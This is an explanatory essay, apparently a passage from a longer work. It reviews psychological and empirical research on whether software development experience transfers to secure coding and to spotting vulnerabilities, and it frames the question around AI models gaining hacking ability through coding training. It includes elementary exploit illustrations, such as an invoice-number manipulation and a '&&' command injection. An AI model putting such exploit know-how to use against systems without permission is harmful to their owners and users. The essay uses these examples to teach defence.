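# Transfer of skill between software development and security: the human evidence and its bearing on AI

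## Building software, breaking software, and what transfer of skill means

Software development means designing and writing computer programs. Software security means protecting those programs from misuse, which includes searching for weaknesses before an attacker does. The two fields draw on much of the same technical knowledge, but security is usually the job of separate specialists. This raises the question of whether people who become good at building software also become good at securing or attacking it.

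The question has become pressing for artificial intelligence. In April 2026 the AI company Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a language model that it released only to selected organisations, so that they could repair their software before such a model became widely available. *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries* (DeepLearning.AI, 2026) reported that Anthropic had not trained the model on security tasks, and that its hacking skills arose from training in coding, reasoning and autonomous behaviour. The UK's AI Security Institute (2026) found that the model could carry out multi-stage attacks on vulnerable networks when testers directed it to and gave it access. Two years earlier, the best models could barely complete beginner-level tasks. People have practised both software development and security for decades, so they are an obvious source of evidence on whether skill in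 one brings skill in the other.

Suppose a web shop has a page that shows customers their invoices. According to the specification, a logged-in customer who clicks on an invoice should see it. The developer's page reads an invoice number from the web address, fetches that invoice from the database and displays it. Every customer who clicks gets the right invoice, so the program works as specified. But a customer who changes the invoice number in the address from 1041 to 1042 sees a stranger's invoice, because the program never checks who owns it.

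The missing check is a vulnerability, a flaw that lets someone make software do what its owner does not allow. An exploit is an input or program that uses a vulnerability. Here the edited address is an exploit, and a short script that requests every number in turn would collect all the shop's billing records. Secure coding means writing software without vulnerabilities, which in this case takes a line or two comparing the invoice's owner with the logged-in customer. Vulnerability discovery means searching existing software for vulnerabilities, for instance by noticing the number in the address and trying another. Almost any developer could write the extra check, but it is harder to realise that the page needs one.

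### Developers, testers and hackers

A developer tries to make a program do what it should, and a tester checks that it does. A hacker here means someone skilled at finding and exploiting vulnerabilities, who works with permission unless stated otherwise. Testers and hackers both look for faults, but usually different kinds.

Wysopal (2003), in *Learning Security QA from the Vulnerability Researchers*, pictured the difference as two mostly overlapping circles, one for what the design calls for and one for what the finished program does. Most testers look for intended functions that the program lacks, while hackers look for functions that nobody intended, such as the ability to read a stranger's invoice. A feature test of the invoice page would still pass, because the page does what it was designed to do.

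Finding unintended behaviour requires what Wysopal calls negative testing, deliberately feeding a program data that no normal user would enter, such as a username of 50,000 characters. Many testers leave such a case out of their plans because they cannot imagine anyone typing it, but attackers try it because overlong input can make a program overwrite its own memory. Hackers automate much of this work with fuzzers, programs that generate large numbers of malformed inputs and watch for a crash. Testers are used to covering a whole application, while hackers start where an outsider can feed in data, especially without logging in. According to Wysopal, hackers almost never examine the program's security features.

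An episode from 1997 shows how different the approaches could be. As Wysopal tells it, a security architect and other senior staff from Microsoft had dinner with two hackers, known as Hobbit and Mudge, to learn how they had found flaws in Windows networking. Hobbit had studied CIFS, the protocol that Windows computers used to share files, by recording the traffic between two of them. He recorded it on a machine with a different operating system, so that no Windows component could alter the data before it reached him. Then he repeated each transaction with slight changes and noted which parts of the messages changed. The Microsoft staff had never thought of doing this. They had design documents that explained each field, and ready-made functions for reading it. They knew how the protocol was supposed to work, but Hobbit's method also revealed behaviour that its designers did not know about.

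This is a single story, told by a security consultant whose company made testing tools, about a time when few people knew such methods. Still, it is a clear case of people who knew a system deeply but had not thought of an effective way to attack it. Wysopal also argues that the lack of documentation helped Hobbit, because it left him no shortcuts.

### What carries over from one task to another

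In psychology, transfer is the effect of skill learned in one task on performance or learning in another. Around 1900, many educators believed that transfer was broad, and that learning Latin strengthened the mind much as exercise strengthens a muscle. Edward Thorndike and Robert Woodworth challenged this idea in 1901. In one experiment, described in *Rethinking Transfer* (Bransford and Schwartz, 1999), participants practised judging the area of rectangles, with feedback, and then judged other shapes. Little of the improvement carried over. Thorndike and Woodworth concluded that practice in one task helps with another only where the two share identical elements.

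They were vague about what an element was. In the 1980s the psychologists Singley and Anderson proposed that it was a production rule, an if-then rule that links a goal and a situation to an action. Their 1989 book on the transfer of cognitive skill sets out the idea at length. Learning one skill should help with another if the two share many rules, but not if they share none, however similar the skills look.

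Anderson (1985), in *Skill Acquisition*, reported a test of this idea with text editors. Some participants spent two days with one line editor, a program that changes text line by line in response to typed commands, and then switched to another with different command names. They were almost as fast as people on their third day with the second editor, and lagged significantly only in locating the line to change, which the two programs handled differently. Skill transferred less well to a screen editor, which displays the text and lets the user move around in it. After four days of line editing, participants were better at using it than complete beginners but far behind people who had used it from the start.

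Even so, transfer from line editors to the screen editor was higher than the theory predicted. Taatgen (2013), in *The Nature and Transfer of Cognitive Skills*, put it at 62 percent, while the count of shared rules predicted 33 percent. Taatgen attributes the difference to elements of skill smaller than production rules, such as comparing two pieces of information, which recur in tasks with quite different content. Expected transfer therefore depends on how finely one divides a skill. Writing a payment page and attacking one probably share few complete procedures, but they share many smaller steps, such as following a value through a program.

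Experiments on writing and evaluating code offer a closer parallel to security, since anyone who searches code for flaws has to work out what it does. On the production-rule account, practice at one should not help with the other, even though both rest on the same facts, because they use different rules and practising one rule does not strengthen the other. *The Role of Examples and Rules in the Acquisition of a Cognitive Skill* (Anderson, Fincham and Douglass, 1997) gives the example of "car", a function in the programming language LISP that returns the first element of a list. A person evaluating code needs the rule that if "car" is applied to a list, the result is the first element. A person writing code needs the rule that if the goal is to get the first element, use "car".

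McKendree and Anderson tested this by training people for four days to evaluate LISP expressions. Anderson reported in 1985 that accuracy at evaluating rose from 58 to 85 percent, and the average time per problem fell from 18.2 to 10.0 seconds. Accuracy at writing equivalent expressions rose only from 71 percent at the end of the first day to 74 percent at the end of the fourth. Anderson's conclusion that there is no transfer when people use the same knowledge in different ways is stronger than the design supports. The first writing test came after a day of practice at evaluating, so the 71 percent would already include any early benefit, and the writing tests contained only a few problems.

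Pennington, Nicolich and Rahm (1995) returned to the question with a more careful method in *Transfer of Training Between Cognitive Subskills*. They modelled both tasks rule by rule, calculated how much transfer the theory predicted, and then trained people and measured it. They found substantially more transfer than predicted, which they attributed to practice also enriching people's factual knowledge of what the instructions do, knowledge that can be used in either task. But as Anderson and colleagues point out, participants were still better at the task they had practised, which an earlier study by Kessler had also found.

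Specificity also seems to grow with practice. Anderson and colleagues taught people rules that worked in both directions and had them practise mainly in one. Over four or five days, people gradually became better at using the rules in the practised direction than in the other. If the same thing happens over a career, long experience of development would greatly improve a person's fluency at building software but add less to the general understanding that might help with breaking it. This is only a hypothesis about professionals, because the experiments were laboratory exercises lasting days.

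Research on learning a second programming language shows that some of what people learned from the first is specific to it and some carries over. *Transfer of Skills Among Programming Languages* (Anderson, 1995) found that students who had learned one of LISP, Prolog and Pascal gained little or nothing in coding speed or accuracy when they started another. Yet students who moved from Prolog to LISP read the instructions for the new language much faster, a gain that a test of coding alone would have missed. The gain was limited to passages about concepts that the two languages share, such as variables and lists.

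In the same research, programmers who already knew two languages and had just solved a problem in Prolog tended to reuse the same method in LISP, even when another method suited LISP better. The Microsoft staff who relied on their design documents may likewise have stuck with a familiar method when another would have suited the task better.

### Direct transfer and savings

Transfer needs two measures, as the students who coded no faster but read faster show. Direct transfer is better performance on a new task without further training. Savings are the share of training time on the new task that earlier skill makes unnecessary. Thorndike and Woodworth measured only direct transfer, but acknowledged that practice might help people learn a new task faster even if it didn't immediately improve their performance on it.

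Bransford and Schwartz argue that this choice of measure explains much of the pessimism about transfer. Most experiments test people without books, colleagues or a second attempt. In one study, they and two colleagues asked fifth graders and college students to write a plan for saving bald eagles. Neither group's plans were close to adequate, so by the usual test the college students' extra education had not helped. The researchers then asked both groups what they would want to find out. The children tended to ask about individual birds, such as how big they are, while the college students asked about predators and the ecosystems that support eagles. Bransford and Schwartz presume that better questions would lead to better learning, which is plausible, though the questions alone do not establish it.

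Savings can be calculated. Payne (1982), in *Conducting Studies of Transfer of Learning*, a guide for researchers on pilot training, gives a formula for the share of aircraft training that practice in a simulator replaces. In general terms it is:

savings = (time without prior skill − time with it) / time without prior skill

If pilots normally need 10 hours in the aircraft to reach a given standard, and pilots with simulator training reach the same standard in 5, the savings are 50 percent of the aircraft hours.

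Suppose a novice needs 1,000 hours of security training to find serious vulnerabilities unaided, and an experienced developer needs 400. The savings are (1,000 − 400) / 1,000, or 60 percent. The developer may still find no more than the novice on the first day. Direct transfer would then be zero, and a test that day would suggest that development experience is useless for hacking, even though it cuts the required training by more than half.

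The formula ignores the time spent learning the first skill. Payne's other measure, the transfer effectiveness ratio, divides the hours saved by the hours spent on that skill. If the developer had spent 10,000 hours learning to build software, the 600 hours saved would be 0.06 hours per hour of development. Teaching someone development first would therefore be a very slow way to train a hacker, but someone who is already a developer would save the 600 hours without any more development training.

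Researchers can decide which pilots train in the simulator first, but they can't randomly assign people to ten years of software development. People who become developers may already have been quicker at technical subjects, in which case some of the 60 percent would reflect aptitude rather than experience.

### Four components of security skill

If transfer depends on what two tasks have in common, it is more useful to divide "security skill" into four components than to treat it as a single skill. Developers practice these components to very different degrees in their daily work.

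System knowledge is an understanding of how programs, operating systems, databases and networks behave. Developers use it constantly. In the invoice example, a person needs it to know that the number in the address selects a record in the database.

Knowledge of vulnerabilities covers the known kinds of flaw, the signs of each and the ways to exploit them. A developer can write working software for years without learning much of this, although books and courses can teach a good deal of it.

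Attention to misuse, or attacker thinking, is the habit of asking how someone could misuse a system. A person with this habit looks at the invoice page and wonders what happens if a customer types a different number. Ordinary development rarely calls for this habit, because specifications mostly describe intended use.

Practised search is the ability to work through a large, unfamiliar system, deciding where to look, what to try and when to move on. Hobbit's message-by-message comparison of Windows traffic is an example. The people who built CIFS never needed to do anything like it, because they could look up the answer.

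## Does programming experience lead to secure code?

Secure coding is the part of security work closest to a developer's ordinary job. Developers already know the language, the tools and the program they are writing, so if their skill transfers to any part of security, it should transfer to this one. Researchers can test this fairly directly by giving programmers a task in which security matters and checking their code for vulnerabilities.

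### Storing passwords

A series of experiments has studied how developers handle one small task, storing users' passwords. If a website keeps the passwords themselves in its database, anyone who steals the database has them all. Developers should instead store a hash of each password, the output of a function that is easy to compute but practically impossible to reverse. At each login, the site hashes what the user typed and compares the result with the stored hash. An attacker who steals the hashes can still try out likely passwords, so developers should also add a salt, a random value that makes each user's hash different, and use a deliberately slow function such as bcrypt. Existing libraries do all of this in a few lines of code, so the task takes little programming skill, but developers have to realise that passwords need this protection.

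*Deception Task Design in Developer Password Studies* (Naiakshina, Danilova and colleagues, 2018) reported on 40 computer science students who wrote the registration function for a university social network. Half of them received an explicit instruction to store the passwords securely. The other half believed the study was about how easy certain programming tools were to use. Without the instruction, two of 20 students attempted a secure solution, and both gave up. With it, 14 of 20 made an attempt and 12 achieved at least some security, all by copying and pasting existing code.

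Of the 28 students who handed in insecure solutions, 15 said that they would have stored the passwords securely for a real employer. In *If you want, I can store the encrypted password* (Naiakshina, Danilova and colleagues, 2019), the researchers therefore posed as a start-up that had just lost its developer and hired 43 freelancers to finish the registration page of a site for sharing sports photos. The freelancers had been programming for eight years on average. The researchers excluded one who suspected a study. Of the 21 freelancers who were prompted to store the passwords securely, 13 did so in their first submission, compared with 4 of the 21 who were not prompted.

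Danilova, Naiakshina and colleagues (2020), in *Replication*, repeated the experiment but told the freelancers that it was a study, and got very similar results. Naiakshina, Danilova and Smith (2022), in *Lessons Learned in Five Years of Conducting Security Studies With Software Developers*, concluded that the deception had made no significant difference, which suggests that the students' excuse mostly does not explain their results.

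| Participants | Secure without a prompt | Secure with a prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Students | 0 of 20 | 12 of 20 |
| Freelancers who believed the job was real | 4 of 21 | 13 of 21 |
| Freelancers who knew it was a study | 5 of 21 | 15 of 22 |

Overall, about 15 percent of participants without a prompt stored passwords securely, compared with about 63 percent of those with one. Researchers often express such a difference as an odds ratio, which is the factor by which a condition changes the odds of an outcome (the chance that it happens divided by the chance that it doesn't). A ratio of 1 means no change. In the first freelancer study, the prompt raised the odds of a secure first submission by an estimated factor of 6.6. With so few participants, the true figure could lie anywhere between about 1.4 and 37, but the same pattern appeared in all three groups.

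The developers' experience had much less effect. Naiakshina and colleagues found no relationship between the security of the freelancers' code and either their years of Java programming or whether they had stored passwords in an earlier job. The study had only about ten people in each combination of prompt and payment, so it could detect only large effects. Still, without a prompt the freelancers did only slightly better than students, and the difference was not statistically significant.

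These figures overstate how many freelancers stored passwords securely, because the researchers counted any kind of hashing as secure. Five of the 13 successful freelancers in the prompted group used MD5, an outdated hash function, without a salt, and scored 1 point out of 7. Others misunderstood the problem. Eight of the 43 freelancers used Base64, a way of rewriting data in different characters that anyone can reverse. Six encrypted the passwords with a secret key, which lets anyone who obtains the key recover every password, and almost all of the six built the key from the website's name.

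When a freelancer submitted code that stored passwords in plain text, the "start-up" asked whether they could also store the passwords securely. Of the 18 freelancers who received this request, 12 then hashed the passwords, four of them with near-perfect scores. One took four minutes to replace plain text with bcrypt and a random salt, so this developer clearly had the skill to write the secure version but had left it out.

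Some developers write insecure code because they forget about security, but others notice the risk and treat it as somebody else's decision. Several freelancers said that security belonged in the client's requirements, and one asked for an extra €20 to add it. Another asked whether to store the passwords securely, then submitted code that stored them in plain text before anyone could reply.

*Don't Blame Developers!* (Naiakshina, 2020), a doctoral thesis on the whole series, reports that 36 company developers submitted significantly more secure solutions than the students, and chose stronger settings than either the students or the freelancers. But they too did better with a prompt than without one. Their advantage may come from experience, though the freelancers also had plenty. It could equally come from what company developers learn from colleagues and internal rules, or from the kind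 of people companies hire.

The programming framework developers use also matters. Half of the students used Spring, which has built-in support for secure password storage, while the rest used a framework that required them to implement hashing and salting themselves. Among students who achieved some security, all but one of the Spring users scored 6 out of 7, while scores with the other framework ranged from 2 to 6.

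A nudge has a smaller effect than a direct instruction. *Do this! Do that!, And nothing will happen* (2021) examined whether developers store passwords more securely if they first write a specification, a description of what the program should do. The improvement was statistically significant but slight. Only 38 percent of the developers remembered to hash the passwords and 14 percent to salt them, although they generally believed that they were storing them correctly. The problem also occurs in code review. In *Code Reviewing as Methodology for Online Security Studies with Developers* (Danilova, Naiakshina and colleagues, 2021), almost half the freelancers asked to review insecure password code wanted to release it.

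### Larger samples and a modest effect of experience

A study of 43 freelancers could easily miss a modest benefit of experience. *Security Developer Studies with GitHub Users* (Acar, Stransky and colleagues, 2017) had a better chance of finding one because it recruited 307 active users of GitHub, a site where programmers share code. It gave them all the same three tasks: a program that shortens web addresses, one that stores login details and one that encrypts text. According to Naiakshina and colleagues, 162 of the 307 participants (53 percent) stored the login details securely.

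Later researchers describe the result on experience in conflicting ways. *Understanding security mistakes developers make* (Votipka, Fulton and colleagues, 2020) cites Acar and colleagues' study, among several, as evidence that security experience affects how secure people's code is, while general development experience does not. The study's own abstract reports nearly the opposite. Security differed with participants' self-reported years of experience, but Acar and colleagues found no statistically significant difference by security background, student status or professional developer status.

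Jost, Horstmann and colleagues (2026), in *The Impact of AI-Assisted Development on Software Security*, interpreted the GitHub result as a benefit of experience and also found such a benefit in their own study. They recruited 159 developers through the freelancing platform Upwork and asked them to build part of a web application in Python, in which users could register, log in, and add or delete links to their websites. A third of the participants worked without AI, a third used the free version of Google's Gemini, and a third used the paid version. The researchers told everyone to pay attention to security.

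Of the 159 solutions, 138 worked. Two researchers checked each working solution against five criteria and gave it a point for each criterion it met. The table shows how often the 47 working solutions written without AI failed these criteria.

| Flaw | What an attacker can do with it | Share of solutions with the flaw |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-site request forgery | Make a logged-in user's browser send a request that the user never intended | 96% |
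| Improper input validation | Enter data that the program should have rejected | 83% |
| Cross-site scripting | Plant code in a page so that it runs in other people's browsers | 79% |
| Insecure password storage | Recover passwords from a stolen database | 40% |
| SQL injection | Smuggle database commands into a form | 21% |

Even with a security prompt, most developers left most of these holes open, and the average score across all three groups was about 2 out of 5. Participants seem to have defended against the attacks they had heard of. Nineteen mentioned taking measures against SQL injection, but only four mentioned cross-site request forgery and two cross-site scripting. Participants also overestimated how secure their work was. Those without AI gave it an average rating of 5.2 on a seven-point scale, although they had met fewer than two of the five criteria.

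More experienced programmers wrote more secure code in a study by Jost and colleagues, but the paper gives two figures for the size of the effect. In the text, they report an odds ratio of 1.43 for an increase of one standard deviation in programming experience, which was about five years in this sample. In their results table, the odds ratio is 1.23, which matches a later sentence in the text that gives a 23 percent increase in the odds.

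The two figures are closer than they look. The researchers illustrate the effect with a developer of average experience who has a 30 percent chance of meeting a criterion, or odds of 0.43 (30 to 70). Multiplying by 1.43 gives odds of 0.61, a 38 percent chance. Multiplying by 1.23 gives odds of 0.53, a 34.5 percent chance. Five more years of programming would therefore raise this developer's chance by 4.5 to 8 percentage points.

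The participants met about 41 percent of the criteria on average, for a score of 2.05. Five more years of experience would raise the expected score to about 2.3 with the lower odds ratio and about 2.5 with the higher one. Both estimates are statistically significant, so experience is associated with more secure code whichever is right. The lower one is probably the safer choice, since it comes from the table for the full statistical model. The effect is small with either estimate. The simple correlation between experience and security score was 0.2, so differences in experience account for about 4 percent of the variation in scores.

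Jost and colleagues also conclude that Gemini cannot fully substitute for programming experience. The average score was 1.81 without AI, 2.07 with the free version and 2.26 with the paid one, but these differences were not statistically significant. However, the estimated odds ratio for the paid version compared with no AI was 1.54, larger than the 1.23 for five years of experience. The experiment therefore gives stronger evidence that experience has a modest effect than that experience matters more than Gemini.

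### What goes wrong when experienced people try to write secure code

Short tasks leave little room for design decisions, and only the people who set them examine the result. *Build It, Break It, Fix It* (Parker, Hicks and colleagues, 2019) describes a contest that gives programmers more time and an opponent. It has three phases of about two weeks each. In the first, teams write a program to a specification that includes security goals. They can use any language and tools, and they score points for programs that are correct and fast.

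In the second phase, teams receive one another's source code and look for flaws. To claim a flaw, a team must submit a test that demonstrates it, which the contest's software usually checks by automatically comparing the program's behaviour with that of a reference version. Builders lose four times as many points for a security flaw as for an ordinary bug. In the last phase, the builders repair their programs. If one repair fixes the problems shown by several tests, the organisers count those problems as one flaw and deduct points only once.

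Three contests in 2015 and 2016 attracted 156 teams. The tasks were a tamper-proof log for a gallery's security system, a cash machine that communicates with its bank, and a database whose users can grant one another access. Most participants came from an online course in cybersecurity. They averaged about ten years of programming experience and had just completed classes on software security and cryptography.

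The clearest finding on builders concerned the choice of programming language. Programs in C and C++ tended to be the fastest, but programs in statically type-safe languages, which rule out many kinds of memory error automatically, were 11 times less likely to have a reported security flaw. Larger teams also tended to write more secure programs, though this result did not quite reach statistical significance. Successful teams typically relied on existing libraries for their cryptography, while unsuccessful ones often left it out or got it wrong. (Teams that had built a qualifying program were also better at finding security flaws in other people's.)

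To find out why the flaws arose, Votipka and colleagues spent about six months reading 94 submissions from these contests and an earlier one. They examined 866 successful attacks by competitors, searched the code for further weaknesses themselves, and ended up with 182 distinct vulnerabilities. These they sorted by cause:

- In 72 cases the team had not attempted a necessary defence.
- In 71 cases the team had attempted one but had misunderstood how it worked.
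- In 39 cases the team had the right idea but made a slip in programming it.

Slips therefore accounted for 21 percent of the vulnerabilities. The rest came from not knowing about a defence or not understanding it.

The missing defences were mostly the less obvious ones. Only five projects failed to encrypt data that needed encrypting, but 23 had no way to detect whether someone had altered it. Encryption keeps outsiders from reading data but in general does not protect it from tampering, though it is natural to assume that it does. A program needs a message authentication code to detect tampering. This is a short tag, computed with a secret key, that stops matching if the data change.

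Misunderstandings could be subtle. One team gave each entry in its log a separate authentication code so that nobody could secretly change an entry. But an attacker could still delete, duplicate or reorder entries, because nothing protected the log as a whole. Another team encrypted its messages using a number that must never repeat, which it generated with a counter. The counter restarted with every transaction, so the number repeated.

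One of the slips was in a defence against replay attacks, in which an attacker records a genuine message, such as an order to pay out money, and sends it again. The team gave every message a one-time number and checked whether that number was already on a list of used ones. The design was sound, but the team left out the single line of code needed to add each number to the list, so every message passed the check.

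The teams in this sample averaged 8.9 years of development experience. Votipka and colleagues found no significant effect of experience on any of the three kinds of vulnerability, and judged that any effect is probably small. This is compatible with Jost's experiment, where five years of experience made a difference of a fraction of a point, an effect that a sample of 94 teams could easily miss.

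### Who writes the vulnerabilities in real projects

Contests and paid tasks last days or weeks, but software repositories record every change to a program and who made it, so researchers can use them to study years of ordinary work. Researchers must distinguish between who wrote most of the vulnerabilities and whose changes are most likely to contain one.

Suppose a project's experienced contributors make 9,000 changes, 18 of them vulnerable, and newcomers make 1,000 changes, 10 of them vulnerable. The experienced contributors have written 64 percent of the vulnerable changes. But only 0.2 percent of their changes are vulnerable, compared with 1 percent of the newcomers', so a newcomer's change is five times as likely to be vulnerable. Someone who compared only the totals would wrongly conclude that experience makes programmers more likely to write vulnerable code.

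For *Identifying the Characteristics of Vulnerable Code Changes* (2014), Bosu and colleagues examined 267,046 code review requests from ten open-source projects and identified 413 vulnerable changes. More experienced contributors wrote most of these, but changes by less experienced contributors were 1.8 to 24 times as likely to be vulnerable, depending on the comparison. The study could count only vulnerabilities that reviewers noticed, so the gap may be partly due to reviewers looking harder at the work of people they don't know.

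Work by Meneely and colleagues on the programming language PHP and the Apache web server is consistent with this evidence. According to a summary by Votipka and colleagues, vulnerabilities were associated with developers who were new to the code, edits to code that someone else had written, and code that had changed a great deal.

These results seem stronger than those of the experiments, but they measure a different kind of experience. A repository records how much someone has contributed to a particular project, so a programmer with twenty years of experience can count as a newcomer. Someone who knows a program well knows which function checks a user's permissions and what the rest of the code assumes about the data it receives, and may avoid vulnerabilities for that reason alone. This is what the previous section called system knowledge, and much of it doesn't carry over to the next project.

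### When experience helps

Experience seems to help most with slips, because avoiding them takes the same care as avoiding any other bug. Votipka and colleagues found that teams that kept their security-critical code in one place, which is ordinary good programming practice, made about 0.36 times as many slips as teams that didn't. One team instead wrote four copies of its access checks, and when it found an error in one, it forgot to correct the other three. But even if every team in the sample had programmed flawlessly, 143 of the 182 vulnerabilities would have remained.

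Experience should also help developers avoid well-known vulnerabilities such as SQL injection, because years of work expose them to these problems and the standard solutions. In Jost's experiment, most people avoided SQL injection even without AI. Developers are less likely to learn about other vulnerabilities through practice, because insecure code usually works. People soon complain if a program calculates an invoice wrongly, but a badly stored password causes no trouble until someone steals the database. Experience had made one of the freelancers hired by Naiakshina and colleagues more confident in MD5, a poor method of storing passwords. He defended it by saying that he had used it many times and had "not faced any security issues."

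Programming experience helps once someone has asked for security. The freelancers who received a follow-up request took a median of just over three hours to act on it, and two-thirds of them ended up with some form of hashing. A person who couldn't program would first have needed months to learn how to build the page. Development skill therefore saves a lot of time even where direct transfer is poor. However, the password experiments are too small to show whether a prompt for security helps experienced developers more than beginners.

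Both the prompt and the safer tools had larger effects than years of experience. The effect sizes can't be compared exactly, because the factor of 6.6 for a prompt and the factor of 1.23 for five years of experience come from different tasks with different scoring. But an organisation that wants secure code would probably gain more by asking for it explicitly and choosing frameworks with secure defaults than by hiring people with five more years of experience.

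### Does a security background make people write safer code?

Experiments so far have not found a clearer benefit from experience in security itself. Acar and colleagues saw no significant difference by security background among their 307 GitHub users. In Jost's experiment, among participants with working solutions, the 82 who reported some security experience scored 1.95 on average and the 56 who reported none scored 2.20. The difference was not statistically significant. With other factors held constant, the odds ratio was 0.77, with a plausible range from 0.55 to 1.10.

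Jost and colleagues suggest that people with a security background may be overconfident and therefore less careful, but their figures offer only limited support for this. Among participants who worked without AI, those with security experience averaged 1.81 and those without it averaged 1.80. A gap appeared only among users of Gemini, and mainly with the paid version, where those without security experience averaged 2.68 and those with it averaged 2.00. Perhaps people who knew little about security accepted more of the tool's suggestions, or asked it about security more often. One said they did not know enough to judge whether the code was insecure. The difference may also be partly chance, since these two groups had only 19 and 31 people.

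The study also defined "security experience" very broadly, to include anyone who had taken a course, worked on security in their spare time or added a security feature to a program. Of the 159 participants, only ten had worked for a security company and three had a degree in security. The result is therefore some evidence about developers with a little security training but almost none about specialists.

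The contest is better evidence of what a course achieves. Votipka and colleagues found no difference in vulnerabilities between teams from the online cybersecurity course and other teams, although the lecture slides showed that the course had covered every defence the contest required. Only three of the course's teams (5 percent) left out an obvious defence, but 55 percent left out at least one of the less obvious ones. These teams had recently heard the relevant lecture but didn't recognise when it applied. Similarly, Naiakshina and colleagues report that earlier work by Bau and colleagues found that freelance web developers knew considerably more about password storage than their programs showed.

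This fits the LISP experiments in the previous section, where practice at evaluating expressions did little to improve people's ability to write them. Someone can learn to explain what a message authentication code is, or even to attack a program that lacks one, without getting into the habit of adding one to their own programs. Parker and colleagues designed their contest partly because they thought people shouldn't assume that good breakers are also good builders.

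These studies may underestimate the effect of a security background, though, because participants in the contest and in Jost's experiment all knew that security mattered. If the main advantage of a security background is that people think of security without a reminder, reminding everyone would hide it. A fair test would give a task that doesn't mention security to specialists and to other developers with equally long careers, and none of these experiments did so.

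Votipka and colleagues also suspect that researchers have measured the wrong thing. Instead of years of experience or certificates, they propose counting the different types of vulnerability a person has found, read about or heard described. Meneely's research on Chromium, the open-source project behind Google's Chrome browser, offers some support for this idea. Code that more developers had reviewed was more likely to contain a vulnerability, perhaps because difficult code attracts more reviewers. The exception was code reviewed by someone who had previously helped review a fix for a vulnerability.

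## Can experienced developers spot vulnerabilities in existing code?

Developers routinely read other people's code, and most organisations have a colleague review each change before it is added to the product. A reviewer's task is in one respect easier than the author's, because the code already exists and the reviewer looks for what is wrong with it. If programming skill carries over to recognising vulnerabilities, experienced developers should do well at such reviews.

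### Code that looks harmless

Some vulnerabilities come from blindspots, library functions whose security consequences developers tend to overlook. A library function is ready-made code that developers can use without reading it. One blindspot is strcpy, a function in the programming language C. It copies text without checking that it fits into the space set aside for it, so text that is too long can overwrite other parts of memory. One developer quoted in *API Blindspots* (Oliveira, Lin and colleagues, 2018) pointed out that the function's name doesn't mark it as unsafe.

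Oliveira and colleagues tested whether developers notice such dangers. They gave six short puzzles to each of 109 people who worked with Java, 70 of them professionals and 39 students. Four of the puzzles contained a blindspot. They told participants that the study was about how developers interpret and reason about code, and didn't mention security.

One puzzle shows a function that sets the date on a Windows server. The function takes text that should be a date, such as 10-12-2015, puts the command "DATE" in front of it, and passes the result to the Windows command line. It then waits for the command to finish and reports whether it succeeded. Participants had to choose what would happen if someone called the function with arbitrary text. The options included an error message, a crash, and the possibility that the function "might do more than change the date."

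A competent Java programmer can follow every line of this code, and the function works correctly when given a normal date. But the Windows command line also accepts several commands in a row, joined by "&&". If someone enters "10-12-2015 && shutdown /s", the server changes its date and then shuts down, so the third option is correct. Readers who assume the text is a date will see nothing wrong unless they ask what else it could contain. A developer can easily fix the function by making it check the text first or accept only a date object.

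Participants answered 46 percent of the ordinary puzzles correctly, but only 29 percent of those with a blindspot. Guessing among the five options in the date puzzle would be right 20 percent of the time. The test was also easier than real work, since the word "arbitrary" in a question about text is a hint that unusual input matters. Participants did not sense that they were missing something. They rated the blindspot puzzles as no more difficult or unfamiliar than the others, and were about as confident in their answers.

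More experienced developers did no better on the blindspot puzzles. Years of programming, a score for technical knowledge and self-rated Java skill did not predict success, and neither did scores on tests of reasoning, working memory and processing speed. The only personal characteristic that predicted success was openness, a personality trait associated with curiosity and imagination.

*Blindspots in Python and Java APIs Result in Vulnerable Code* (Brun, Lin and colleagues, 2023) repeated the experiment with 129 new developers and 22 new puzzles in Python. Participants solved 74 percent of the ordinary puzzles and 36 percent of those with a blindspot. Experience and expertise again made no significant difference, and this time neither did openness. People with better long-term memory scored higher, but that could easily be chance, because the researchers tested seven cognitive abilities.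 Even if none of them mattered, there would be about a 30 percent chance that at least one would pass the usual threshold for significance.

The size of the gap is less certain than its existence. The blindspot puzzles used different code and asked different questions from the others, so some may simply have been harder. The gap also seems to depend a good deal on the individual puzzles, since it was widest for the most complex code in Java but for the simplest in Python. Brun and colleagues speculate that people are careless with Python code that looks easy, but only three of the 22 Python puzzles were in the most complex group.

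### What a missing effect of experience can rule out

Experience may help people spot vulnerabilities even though these experiments found no statistically significant effect. Data that are compatible with no effect may also be compatible with a large one. The range of plausible values for the effect shows whether a large one can be ruled out.

In the Java experiment, the estimated odds ratio for years of programming was 0.81, so more experience went with slightly lower scores. The plausible range ran from 0.15 to 4.45. If half of a less experienced group reached a certain score, 13 percent of a more experienced group would reach it at the low end of that range and 82 percent at the high end. The estimate is too imprecise to distinguish between these cases, or to rule out a modest benefit like the odds ratio of 1.23 that Jost and colleagues found for secure coding.

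Experience did not significantly predict success on the ordinary puzzles either (the estimate was 3.47, with a range from 0.71 to 17), although it almost certainly helps people understand everyday Java code. The lack of a detected effect on the blindspot puzzles is therefore weak evidence that experience doesn't help with them. Each person worked on only two ordinary puzzles and four with blindspots, which gives a crude measure of ability. The professionals and students also had similar experience, having programmed for an average of 6.3 and 5.8 years respectively.

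Brun and colleagues tried to strengthen the case with Bayes factors, which compare how well the data fit two hypotheses, here that experience has an effect and that it has none. They treat values between 0.33 and 1 as inconclusive and lower values as favouring no effect. In the Python study, the values for experience and expertise were below 0.0001. This is good evidence against a large benefit but weaker evidence against a small one, because the result depends on how large an effect the first hypothesis assumes. If that hypothesis allows for very large effects, data that show a small benefit can still favour "no effect".

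The most recent study of blindspots, *Software Vulnerabilities as Cognitive Blindspots* (Ivory, Towse and colleagues, 2026), tested 37 freelancers on eight Python puzzles. Blindspots again made puzzles much harder, and neither programming experience nor security knowledge had a significant effect. The Bayes factors favoured no effect in both cases. But the researchers estimated that a study would need 144 participants to have a good chance of detecting the small benefit they saw from Python experience, 203 for the small disadvantage of general technical proficiency, and 1,517 for the tiny disadvantage of security experience. On these estimates, 37 people were far too few.

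The estimates are rough because Ivory and colleagues generated 740 artificial observations by adding random noise to the data from their 37 real participants. This shows how large a study would have to be if the patterns were real, but not whether they are. The researchers also suspect that some participants used ChatGPT. On a short reasoning test that most people find difficult, 78 percent answered all three questions correctly, compared with 17 percent in the original research on the test. ChatGPT solved six of the seven reasoning questions when the researchers tried it. Anyone who also used it for the code puzzles would have obscured the connection between experience and score.

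### Reviewing longer pieces of code

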